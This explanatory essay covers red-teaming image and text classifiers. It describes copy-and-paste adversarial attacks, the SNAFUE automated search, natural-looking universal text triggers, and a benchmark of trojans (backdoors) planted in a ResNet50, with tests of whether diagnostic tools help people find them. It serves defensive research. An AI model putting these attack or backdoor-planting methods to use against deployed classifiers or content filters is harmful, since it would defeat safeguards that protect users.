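The bee example is good evidence that coloured lights can change this classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly", but weaker evidence of how often they do. A confidence of 55% means the classifier was already unsure about this bee, and bees and flies look alike, so a modest effect could be enough to change the answer. The team tried up to ten natural patches for each attack, and from 50 source photographs they published the six in which the pasted object had raised the target confidence most. The average confidences they give are for those six. Almost any pasted object would raise the confidence in "fly" for a few bees out of 50, so the selected pictures don't show whether the lights work reliably or only on a few photographs.

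A better test would choose the object in advance, paste it into all 50 photographs and do the same with unrelated objects of the same size. If the classifier labelled many more photographs as flies with traffic lights than with, say, teapots, that would support the explanation drawn from the patches, because chance alone would not predict the difference.

Even a perfect result would only partly answer the objection. It would show that the visible feature is enough to cause the mistake, but much of the original patch's strength might still come from something else. Real objects pasted by hand are generally weaker than optimised patches, as one would expect if the patches use both the visible feature and something else. This may not matter much to a developer, because the traffic light could cause the mistake in an actual photograph, whatever made the patch work.

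If a pasted object had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because the patch may depend on a hidden pattern, or the person may have guessed the wrong object or chosen a poor photograph of the right one. This happened in a small way when the team tried to make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies. The patches for that pair looked different from those for bees, as one would expect if the source class matters. But the team did not claim that the attack they designed, which combined traffic lights with bees, was a genuine failure.

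### Earlier attacks made by hand

Other researchers had already made copy-and-paste attacks by starting from the classifier's internal activations. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an earlier ImageNet classifier. They grouped similar activations and synthesised a picture of what each group responded to. They then compared the groups that favoured one class with those that favoured a similar one.

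When the researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found a round, shiny, metallic shape on the scuba side that also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. They pasted what looked like part of a locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller to push the answer towards "scuba diver". Another detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", while a bigger one changed it to "baseball", which is arguably correct.

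Their third example, in which adding noodles changes the classification from frying pan to wok, probably has a different cause. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. A developer might fix that by collecting more photographs of noodles in frying pans. In the baseball example, the network has to learn to distinguish two things that it represents in the same way, and it isn't obvious which photographs would help.

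Carter and colleagues also measured success more systematically than most later work. They tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 photographs, and the patches changed the classifier's answer to the target class in about 40% of cases. This rose to about 50% when they could choose the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared each patch with a square of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering the original object. They caution that not every pair of classes has such a weakness, that they tested only one network, and that optimised adversarial patches are far more reliable.

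The name "copy-paste" comes from Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron is a single unit of a network, which computes one activation for each part of the image. Mu and Andreas marked the places where a neuron was most active and compared them with human labels for what was in the picture. They scored an explanation by its overlap with the neuron:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the explanation applies}}{\text{pixels where either is true}}$$

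To explain a neuron, a program searched for the best-scoring combination of labels joined by "and", "or" and "not". For one neuron in a network that recognises scenes, it found "water or river, and not blue". This neuron counted towards "swimming hole", and colouring the water in a photograph blue changed the network's answer to "grotto". Another neuron that counted towards "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor made the network answer "clean room".

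The blue water misled several other networks trained on the same photographs, while the igloo misled only the network Mu and Andreas had examined. They take the first as a sign of bias in the training data and the second as a quirk of that network. They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the network usually kept its original answer. Above that size, the igloo changed the answer quite reliably. A cradle pasted into a street could change the answer to "fire escape", but less reliably. The cradle probably works because of its bars, since Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes and seemed to detect vertical rails.

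The method also worked on text. Mu and Andreas examined a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and found a neuron that responded to the word "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The network correctly answered that a sentence about three women preparing a meal implied that the ladies were cooking. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that the two sentences contradicted each other. The mistake is obvious to a reader, as it was with the rewrites that fooled the injury filter.

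These explanations fit the neurons only loosely. The area shared by a neuron and its best explanation, as a fraction of the area that either one covered, averaged 0.059 with a single label and 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas warn against taking an explanation as proof of what causes a decision, or the lack of one as proof that a network has not learned a bias. Pasting the object in is a more direct check, because it tests whether changing the input changes the decision.

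Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed labels with short descriptions that a program writes for each neuron. They looked for neurons whose descriptions mentioned very different things, and chose one that responded to both animals and vehicles and strongly influenced the answers "hermit crab" and "jeep". To provoke mistakes, they pasted objects that the neuron responded to into three photographs without animals or vehicles.

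The two methods that start from a neuron are less useful for investigating a particular failure, because the researcher finds an odd neuron and then sees which classes it affects. A developer of a car's vision system would want to choose a dangerous mistake first, such as classifying a pedestrian as a street sign, and then look for what could cause it. Feature-level adversaries allow this because the attacker chooses both the source and the target.

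### What the manual method can't cover

Copy-and-paste attacks also happen outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues cite a 2019 study of people who inserted other images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters. These people presumably worked by trial and error, without understanding the filter's neurons. To find such weaknesses first, a developer has to search more widely than they do.

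The manual method is poorly suited to that. Someone has to look at each set of patches, think of an object, find photographs of it and try them. People tend to see objects they already know or expect, so they may overlook a feature that has no obvious name. The patches would not reveal a fault triggered by something BigGAN, the generator, cannot draw. Each extra demand on the patch, such as a good disguise or resistance to distortion, makes successful ones rarer and increases the screening needed.

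As a result, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, knew of only nine successful copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers: three by Carter's team, three by Hernandez's and three from the 2021 work on feature-level adversaries. They leave out the attempt to get traffic lights classified as flies, which they say failed. Each of Hernandez's attacks was made for a single photograph, so nobody knew whether it would work on others of the same class. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target, far too many to examine by hand. The same paper introduced SNAFUE to search for these attacks automatically.

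## Automating the search for copy-and-paste attacks

SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) automates the middle step of the manual method, in which a person had to notice, for example, that some coloured circles looked like a traffic light. As in the manual method, the program begins by synthesising patches for a chosen pair of classes. It then searches a large collection of photographs for those whose embeddings are closest to the embeddings of the synthetic patches, and a person looks at the results. Casper and colleagues presented SNAFUE at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety and tested it on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50 that was also trained on ImageNet.

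The idea is that inputs with similar embeddings should have similar effects. Suppose a synthetic patch makes the classifier label photocopiers as printers, and a photograph of a cat has nearly the same embedding as the patch. Then pasting in the cat may also make the classifier answer "printer". SNAFUE found this example.

### The search step by step

For one source class and one target class, the search works like this:

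1. Train 30 synthetic patches to make the classifier label any photograph of the source class as the target, wherever the patch lands. Keep the 10 most effective.
2. Run those 10 patches through the classifier and record their embeddings at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. In ResNet18, each embedding is a list of 512 numbers, none of them negative.
3. Record the embeddings of 265,457 natural images in the same way.
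4. Weight the patches' embeddings to emphasise what the successful patches have in common.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural image and every patch, and rank the images by their highest similarity to any patch.
6. Drop every image for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes, and take the 300 highest-ranked images that remain.
7. Paste each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the 10 that raise the classifier's confidence in the target the most.

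The synthetic patches are feature-level adversaries with fewer restrictions. Casper and colleagues kept the penalty for resembling the target but dropped the terms that made patches look realistic, since nobody has to interpret these patches. They also let the attack change the generator's input as well as its internal activations, which made the patches stronger.

The natural images, which need no labels, came from ImageNet's validation set and several other public collections, and included materials and textures as well as objects. The collections listed in the paper add up to 245,457 images, 20,000 fewer than its stated total. Each patch covers about 15% of the photograph, compared with about 6% in the earlier work on feature-level adversaries.

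Step 6 is meant to keep out pictures of the target itself. It rejects an image even if the classifier ranks "printer" only tenth.

### What the search costs

Testing every natural image directly would take 265,457 × 50 insertions, or about 13 million runs of the classifier for each pair of classes. SNAFUE tests only 300 images, which takes 15,000 runs. The embeddings of the natural images don't depend on the pair, so the program computes them once and reuses them in every search.

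New synthetic patches have to be trained for each pair, and this takes most of the computing time. Training each patch uses 64 batches of 32 insertions, so 30 patches need about 61,000 insertions, and each insertion also requires backpropagating through the classifier and the image generator.

To see where they could save time, Casper and colleagues varied the number of synthetic patches they trained and the number of natural images they screened, using 100 random pairs of classes. Screening more natural images gave better final patches. Training more synthetic patches made little difference between 4 and 64, probably because the patches for a given pair are largely redundant, so a developer could train far fewer than 30. But redundant patches may all exploit the same weakness, causing the search to miss others. Casper and colleagues suggest that future work try to synthesise more varied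 patches.

### Weighting the embeddings

The first weight applies to the features, meaning the 512 positions in the embedding. Let $V_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ for synthetic patch $i$, and let $M$ be the number of patches. The coefficient of variation measures how much a feature varies between patches, relative to its average:

$$\mathrm{cv}_j=\frac{s_j}{\mu_j+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean of $V_{ij}$ over the patches, and $s_j$ is the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $M-1$ before taking the square root. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The weight of the feature is then

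$$w_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathrm{cv}_j>1\\ 1-\mathrm{cv}_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature with the same value in every patch has a weight of 1. Features that vary more have lower weights because they are less likely to be what makes the patches work.

Suppose there are two features and two patches, with embeddings (4, 1) and (4, 3). The first feature is 4 in both patches, so its weight is 1. The second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so its coefficient of variation is 0.71 and its weight is 0.29. The weighted embeddings are (4, 0.29) and (4, 0.88).

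The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The table gives the highest similarity of three candidate images to either patch.

| Candidate | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| (1, 5) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The candidate (5, 0) ranks above (1, 5) with or without the weights, but the weights widen the gap. They also move (5, 0) ahead of (3, 3), which ranked first without them because it closely resembles the second patch in both features.

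Casper and colleagues apply the weights only to the patches, not to the natural images. As a result, even an exact copy of the second patch, (4, 3), has a similarity of only 0.91 and ranks below (5, 0). The search penalises an image for having a high value on a low-weight feature instead of ignoring that feature.

This weighting can hide a weakness that only some of the patches exploit. If a feature is equally active in five of ten patches and absent from the rest, its coefficient of variation is 1.05 and its weight is zero. Ranking images by their similarity to *any* patch seems designed to allow for different ways of causing the same mistake, but the weighting makes these harder to find.

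The second weight is meant to give more influence to the patches that fool the classifier best. If $\delta_i$ is the average increase in the target's confidence caused by patch $i$, then

$$h_i=\frac{\delta_i-\delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min}}$$

The program treats negative values of $\delta_i$ as zero. It multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a weight, which is 1 for the best patch and 0 for the worst.

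As described, this weighting has almost no effect, because multiplying an embedding by a positive number changes its length but not its angle, so its cosine similarity to every image stays the same. In the example, halving (4, 0.29) gives (2, 0.15), which points in the same direction. The only exception is the worst patch, whose embedding becomes all zeros and has no direction. In effect, the formula would discard one of the ten patches and treat the other nine equally. The weight would matter if the program applied it to the similarities instead, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it does.

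### How often the patches worked

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program, SNAFUE, could reproduce nine copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that researchers had found by hand. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases, the patches showed features similar to the ones people had found, along with some that people had not. These tests used ResNet18, while Carter's attacks were on InceptionV1 and the traffic light had fooled ResNet50, so at least some of these weaknesses are probably common among networks trained on ImageNet.

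The larger experiment covered 5,000 pairs of similar classes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Casper and colleagues chose as targets the five classes that the network most often confused with it. They used ten natural patches per pair, 50,000 in total, and measured each patch's success by how much it raised the share of source photographs that the classifier labelled as the target.

By this measure, 3,451 of the 50,000 patches (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. Of the 5,000 best patches, one for each pair, 963 (about 19%) did. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. One success per pair is a low standard, because each pair had 500 chances (ten patches, each tried on 50 photographs) and the network already tended to confuse the two classes.

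These success rates are also probably a little too high. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the researchers apparently used the same photographs to choose the ten patches and to measure their success. Some patches would have been chosen because they happened to work on those photographs, and would do worse on new ones.

### What the control shows

Casper and colleagues ran the same screening on patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches. So for someone who only wants the classifier to output "carton", pasting in a piece of a carton is a better approach than running SNAFUE.

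A developer learns nothing when a pasted picture of a carton makes the classifier answer "carton", because that answer is reasonable when there is a carton in the image. If a pasted picture of a cat produces the same answer, that points to a mistake the developer can describe and look for elsewhere. SNAFUE's patches are useful because people can describe them, though the control shows that they are not unusually effective.

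It therefore matters how many of the patches people can describe. Casper and colleagues say they found hundreds of easily described sets of vulnerabilities, but they don't explain how they counted them, and they acknowledge cherry-picking the examples they show. Some of the 3,451 successful patches may also have passed the filter despite showing something close to the target. The number of distinct, describable mistakes is thus smaller than the number of successful patches, and may be much smaller.

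The experiment also lacks a control for the search. If the researchers had drawn 300 images at random from the collection, dropped those that resembled the target and kept the best ten, some of the ten would have worked too. The difference between that result and 6.9% would show how much the synthetic patches and the embeddings contribute beyond the final screening.

### From clothing to traffic

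Confusing similar classes can be dangerous, and Casper and colleagues give the example of a car that can't tell a red traffic light from a yellow one. But many of the worst mistakes involve classes that have little in common. To study how a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian, the team chose ten classes of clothing, which tend to appear in photographs with people, and ten traffic-related classes, including fire engine, street sign and traffic light. They ran SNAFUE on all 100 pairs.

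Most of the synthetic patches succeeded on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches fooled the classifier on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had at least one such patch.

Casper and colleagues conclude that either SNAFUE or copy-and-paste attacks in general may be limited when the two classes are unrelated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The synthetic patches show that the classifier can make these mistakes, but the patches may depend on patterns that no ordinary photograph contains. Alternatively, suitable photographs may exist, but the collection lacked them or the ranking placed them too low.

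If no natural object can make the classifier mistake a jersey for a street sign, the remaining danger comes from people who deliberately put up printed patches. If such objects exist and the search missed them, a car could encounter one by accident. The search found almost no strong natural patches, which is weak evidence that none exist and not enough to show that a system is safe to use on the road. The test also differed from real driving because it used a classifier that assigns one label to a whole photograph, and it used clothes as a stand-in for people.

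### Biased data and faulty representations

The clearest attacks SNAFUE found fall into two groups that need different repairs. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope makes the network classify it as a carton, which Casper and colleagues attribute to the training data. Cats like to sit in boxes, so ImageNet's photographs of cartons presumably include a fair number of cats, and the network learned to treat a cat as evidence of a carton. They give the same explanation for why pasting young children into photographs of bicycles built for two makes the network classify them as tricycles.

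In these cases, the network has learned a real pattern in its training data. A network that learned the data perfectly would make the same mistake, so the fix is to change the data, perhaps by adding photographs of cats with envelopes and of cartons without cats.

In the second group, black and white birds can push the answer towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". Photographs of fiddler crabs probably don't often include cars, so appearing together in photographs is an unlikely explanation. Casper and colleagues think that the network represents the two things in each pair in nearly the same way, so anything with the right colours or shapes counts as evidence for the class. Carter's baseball and great white shark were an example of this.

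They assigned their examples to the two groups by judgement, and used the word "presumably" when explaining the second. Counting the cats in the carton photographs would test the first explanation. Another test would be to paste the same patch into photographs shown to other networks trained on the same data, as Mu and Andreas did with their blue water and igloo. If the cat causes errors in all of them, the data is the likely cause. If the birds cause errors only in ResNet18, the fault is probably particular to that network. This second test isn't conclusive, because networks with similar designs may learn similar shortcuts.

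Casper and colleagues suggest using SNAFUE to look for harmful demographic biases in deployed systems, where the first kind of fault would be the main concern. They also propose using the patches for adversarial training, or to find and edit the parts of the network that cause a mistake. They tried neither of these uses for the patches, so it is still unknown whether their discoveries can make a classifier safer.

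### Five ways the search can fail

SNAFUE's most basic limit is that it can't find a feature that fools the classifier unless some image in its collection shows that feature. A larger collection helps, and images are easy to add because they need no labels. *SD-NAE* (2023) instead generates images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using gradients from the classifier to guide it toward images that still look like their true class but that the classifier gets wrong. This avoids the need for a fixed collection, but the generated images may show things that don't exist.

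The search can also miss an image that is in the collection. Casper and colleagues tested this by planting four faults, called trojans, in ResNet18. Each trojan made the network mislabel a particular class in response to a particular small image. They then added the four trigger images to the collection, so they knew which images the search should find.

| Trigger image | Rank among 265,457 |
|---|---|
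| Clownfish | 63 |
| Strawberry | 2,592 |
| Green star | 2,899 |
| Smiley face | 36,106 |

Only the clownfish trigger was in the top 300, so only it reached the final screening. SNAFUE kept it, along with two other pictures of clownfish. For the strawberry trigger, SNAFUE selected pictures of goldfish of a similar colour, which might have given an investigator a partial clue. In a later version of the test, reported by Casper and colleagues in 2023, SNAFUE recovered two of four triggers.

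The strawberry and the green star were both in the top 1.1% of the collection, so the ranking had come fairly close to selecting them. Screening 3,000 images instead of 300 would have included both, though it wouldn't have helped with the smiley face. It would have taken 150,000 runs of the classifier per pair, which is a lot of computation across 5,000 pairs but reasonable for a few mistakes that a developer considers dangerous.

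A third problem is that the filter lets through images that resemble the target. SNAFUE selected such images for the smiley face and the green star. In another search, meant to make the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, it chose pictures of African elephants. The attack worked, but the researchers learned only that the network confuses two kinds of elephant. Also excluding close relatives of the target might fix this, though for similar classes it could remove many legitimate finds.

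The remaining two failures concern interpretation. Sometimes the ten images have nothing obvious in common, as with the patches that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies. In other sets, the images share several features, and a person can't tell by looking which ones matter. In the set that made the classifier mistake redbones for vizslas, another breed of dog, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared in several images.

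More experiments could settle some of the ambiguous cases. A researcher could paste in grass with no animal, or a brown animal against a grey background, and see which still changes the classifier's answer. Testing on new pictures would also be useful when the explanation seems obvious. If black and white birds really produce the answer "killer whale", photographs of magpies that weren't used in the search should too.

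### Replacing the human interpreter

With 5,000 pairs of classes, somebody has to look at 5,000 sets of ten patches. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this last step with two models. They used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to caption each patch separately, then asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to summarise from the ten captions what all or most of the patches shared.

They tried this on five sets that people had found easy to describe:

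| What people saw | What the models reported |
|---|---|
| Cats | Cats in various settings and poses |
| Young children | Children and babies in various settings and poses |
| Black and white birds | Birds in various settings and poses |
| Parallel lines | No clear common theme |
| Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The models did well when the common feature was a kind of object but failed when it was a colour or pattern, which mattered most in the second group of faults. A developer who read that birds cause the answer "killer whale" might test a robin or a parrot, find no effect and dismiss the warning.

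The two-stage design probably caused much of the trouble. BLIP captioned each image separately, so its captions could omit a shared detail, such as a car being red, and ChatGPT couldn't recover that detail from the captions alone. Casper and colleagues conclude that people clearly outperformed this pair of models at the task. Newer models that can process several images at once might detect the shared colour, but they would face the same difficulty with the redbones, where even a perfect description of the images would not show which feature was responsible.

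People can also misinterpret these images. When the 2023 study asked them to identify planted triggers from the pictures, they chose correctly less than half the time with SNAFUE, even though it was among the best methods.

### A version for text

Casper and colleagues suggest that a version of SNAFUE could find natural phrases that make language models fail. They expect this to be more efficient than using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. Unlike Redwood's project, it would not need people to write them. The procedure would presumably start by computing embeddings that push a text classifier towards a chosen mistake, then search a large collection of real phrases for similar embeddings and insert the best candidates into test passages.

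For the injury filter, this could avoid part of the labelling problem that caused Redwood's automated attackers to fail, because adding a phrase to a passage usually leaves the injury in place. A program could search for harmless lists like the one in the exploding-eyes snippet without a person checking every attempt. A person would still need to check some of them, because a phrase such as "in the film they were watching" can turn a real injury into a fictional one.

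Text also makes the search harder. A phrase's meaning depends on the words around it, so its embedding alone may poorly predict its effect in a passage. The final screening would catch the failures, but it can test only the phrases ranked near the top.

Researchers had already looked for phrases that fool text classifiers. A 2019 method by Wallace and others found universal triggers, which are short strings of words that cause mistakes when placed in front of almost any input. One was "zoning tapping fiennes", which is easy for a person or a simple program to spot. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tried to find triggers that read more like English.

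They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers $n$ into a short phrase $t$. The attack puts the phrase in front of many inputs $x$ with the same correct label $y$, and adjusts the numbers to raise the loss of the classifier $F$:

$$n_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(n_0)}\big[\,n_k+\eta\,\nabla_{n_k}L\big(F([t;x]),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $[t;x]$ is the phrase followed by the input. $\Pi$ keeps the numbers within $\epsilon$ of their starting point $n_0$, because the generator tends to produce bad text far from the random numbers it was trained on. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used on pixels, applied to the input of a generator. Song and colleagues ran it from 256 starting points and chose among the results by a score that combined the classifier's accuracy with how unlikely the phrase was under GPT-2, an early language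 model.

One test used a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Triggers could not contain words from a list of emotive words, so that they would not change the meaning of the review. The classifier correctly labelled 83% of negative reviews without a trigger, but only 20% with "combined energy efficiency" in front. The most effective eight-word trigger reduced this to 9%, compared with 3% for the older method. Triggers made against this classifier also lowered the accuracy of one built on a different language model by 14 to 51 percentage points.

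The triggers were more natural than those from the older method but still noticeably odd. People judged 44% of the attacked texts natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for real text.

A second test shows how an added phrase can change the correct answer. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and Song and colleagues put "some black women taking the photo last month" in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence had originally followed from the first, accuracy fell from 90% to zero. But the added words make a new claim that the first sentence usually doesn't support, so the classifier was probably right to change many of its answers. An automated search on the injury filter would also need to avoid counting correct answers as mistakes.

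Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, made triggers for film reviews more natural by restricting the parts of speech and penalising phrases that a language model finds unlikely. Their triggers reduced the classifier's accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. Training the classifier on the triggers raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

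Other work covers the first half of the proposed method, attacking the embeddings. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) attacks a text's embeddings and uses a decoder to turn the result back into words. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) computes harmful changes to the embeddings of an injury classifier trained on Redwood's story data, then trains the classifier on them without converting them into text. Nobody appears to have published the second half, a search for real phrases whose embeddings come closest to such an attack.

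## Testing whether diagnostic tools help people find planted faults

If SNAFUE suggests that a pasted cat makes a network label a photograph "carton", a researcher can test this by pasting cats into new photographs. Learning what the search missed is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a network trained on more than a million photographs. If the search finds ten genuine faults, they could be most of the network's faults or a tiny fraction of them.

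Researchers who plant a trojan in a classifier know which fault a diagnostic tool should find. A trojan makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer when it sees a chosen trigger, and Casper's team used faults of this kind to test SNAFUE. Security researchers worry most about triggers that people can't see, but Casper and colleagues chose triggers that anyone would recognise because they wanted to know whether diagnostic tools help people. Their 2023 benchmark consists of 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A tool does well if someone who sees only its output can identify the trigger.

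### Twelve faults with known causes

The team planted the trojans by altering a small share of ImageNet's training images and fine-tuning a pretrained network on the modified dataset for two epochs.

Patch trojans respond to a small picture anywhere in the image. The team pasted a 64-by-64-pixel picture into one in every 3,000 training images, which were 224 by 224 pixels, and changed the labels of those images. They varied the picture's colours and position, and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to associate sharp edges with the wrong label. Style trojans respond to the look of the whole image. The team made these using style transfer, which redraws a photograph with the colours and textures of another picture, such as one of elephant skin.

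For the natural-feature trojans, the team changed only labels. For example, a separate network found photographs containing a fork, and the team relabelled them "cicada". Each of these trojans involved relabelling about one in 1,500 training images. These trojans are probably the closest to ordinary faults, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

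Four of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of photograph. The team taught the network this restriction by also adding the trigger to photographs of other classes without changing their labels.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list how often each trigger produces its wrong answer:

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Wrong answer | Success rate |
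|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Anything | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Anything | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Anything | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Anything | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
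| Fork | Natural feature | Anything | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Anything | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Anything | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Anything | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The 2023 paper reports 40% or more for all but one of the natural-feature trojans, but in this list only the donut reaches 40%. The paper also reports that planting the trojans lowered the network's overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. A developer who looked only at the test score could easily have accepted the network.

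### Saliency methods and the edge detector

Saliency methods are among the most common tools for examining a classifier. They score each pixel of a given image by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer, so they can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the developer's images. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these methods on an easier task, using 100 photographs that already contained patch triggers. They measured how closely each map of scores matched the trigger's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in an image without using the classifier.

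Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

The measure may have been unfair to some of these methods. It correlated their output pixel by pixel with a solid square, so a method that marked only a few decisive pixels inside the square would score badly despite marking the right place. Occlusion tends to produce solid blocks, which suit the measure. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because earlier studies using other measures also found saliency methods weak at debugging.

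### What 1,000 people could recognise

The main test was harder, because the tools had to reconstruct a trigger without any image that contained it. Casper's team tried seven existing methods. One was TABOR, which other researchers had designed to detect trojans. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a neuron or a class score as strongly as possible. The other two were pixel-level adversarial patches and the team's own feature-level adversaries. The team added two new methods, SNAFUE and a version of feature-level adversaries that trains the image generator itself so that it can produce a range of patches.

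The team gave each tool a large advantage by specifying which wrong answer to look for and, where it mattered, which class of photograph to start from. A developer searching for unknown faults would have to try many such combinations.

Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine tools. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning so that the questions wouldn't be too easy.

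With the best single tool, people chose the right answer 49% of the time on average. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers would have come from real recognition. The best-performing tools were the two kinds of feature-level adversary, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualisation that targets the class score. The group that saw images from all nine tools scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

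SNAFUE worked well even though its collection of photographs didn't include the patch triggers, so at best it could show participants something similar. Visualising individual neurons inside the network worked less well than visualising the output for the target class. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually uses many neurons together to recognise a trigger, and a person who looks at ten of them separately sees a lot that is unrelated to the fault.

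No tool reliably helped people find the style trojans. A few scores on these were misleadingly high, because people had to pick one of the options and could pick the right one even from a useless image. TABOR's images were essentially noise, and the team suspects that the noise sometimes resembled the right option more than the others by chance. The scores are also imprecise, because with 100 people per question, each has a standard error of up to five points. Two tools' scores on a given trojan would have to differ by as much as 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

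The team also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a network that produces comparable embeddings for images and text. This would have made the test much cheaper to repeat, but people did better and more consistently than CLIP.

The ranking of the tools is less certain than the finding that people were wrong more than half the time with every tool. Three of the four leading tools came from the people who designed the benchmark. They also set up the rival tools, and most of the triggers they chose were recognisable objects in one part of the picture, which their own tools are good at drawing. Nothing suggests that they biased the comparison on purpose, and the fourth leading tool came from other researchers.

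### Outside teams try the same network

The 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, gave other researchers two challenges. One was to beat the 49% record on the same 12 trojans. The other was to identify four more natural-feature trojans that the organisers had planted in the network and kept secret.

A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record by improving the generator-based version of feature-level adversaries. FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, came second among the competitors. It synthesises a rough patch, uses a CLIP model to describe it in words, and then has an image generator redraw it to fit the description.

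*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives FEUD's results for each trojan. They average 45%, so only Yun's team can have beaten the old record. People recognised patch triggers 59% of the time and natural features 63% of the time, but style trojans only 12.5% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

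For the apple, only 3% of people answered correctly. FEUD's caption described somebody holding a blue and green object, and its pictures evidently led people to choose a wrong option, so they would have done better with no picture.

The guesses at the secret trojans were more encouraging:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
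| Trigger's success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Two entries identified all four. One of them, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, tests a long list of words instead of drawing images. It uses CLIP to turn each word into a direction in the network's activations, then ranks the words by how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for the suspect class.

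Most of the top words would normally not indicate a trojan, since a network should connect "drumstick" with "drum". Nicolson therefore compared the results with those from an ordinary ImageNet network and kept the words that were important only for the network with trojans. Yun's team also compared the network with a clean one. Needing a clean network is a serious limitation when looking for natural faults, because a developer has no copy of the network without them. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably share any fault that came from the data.

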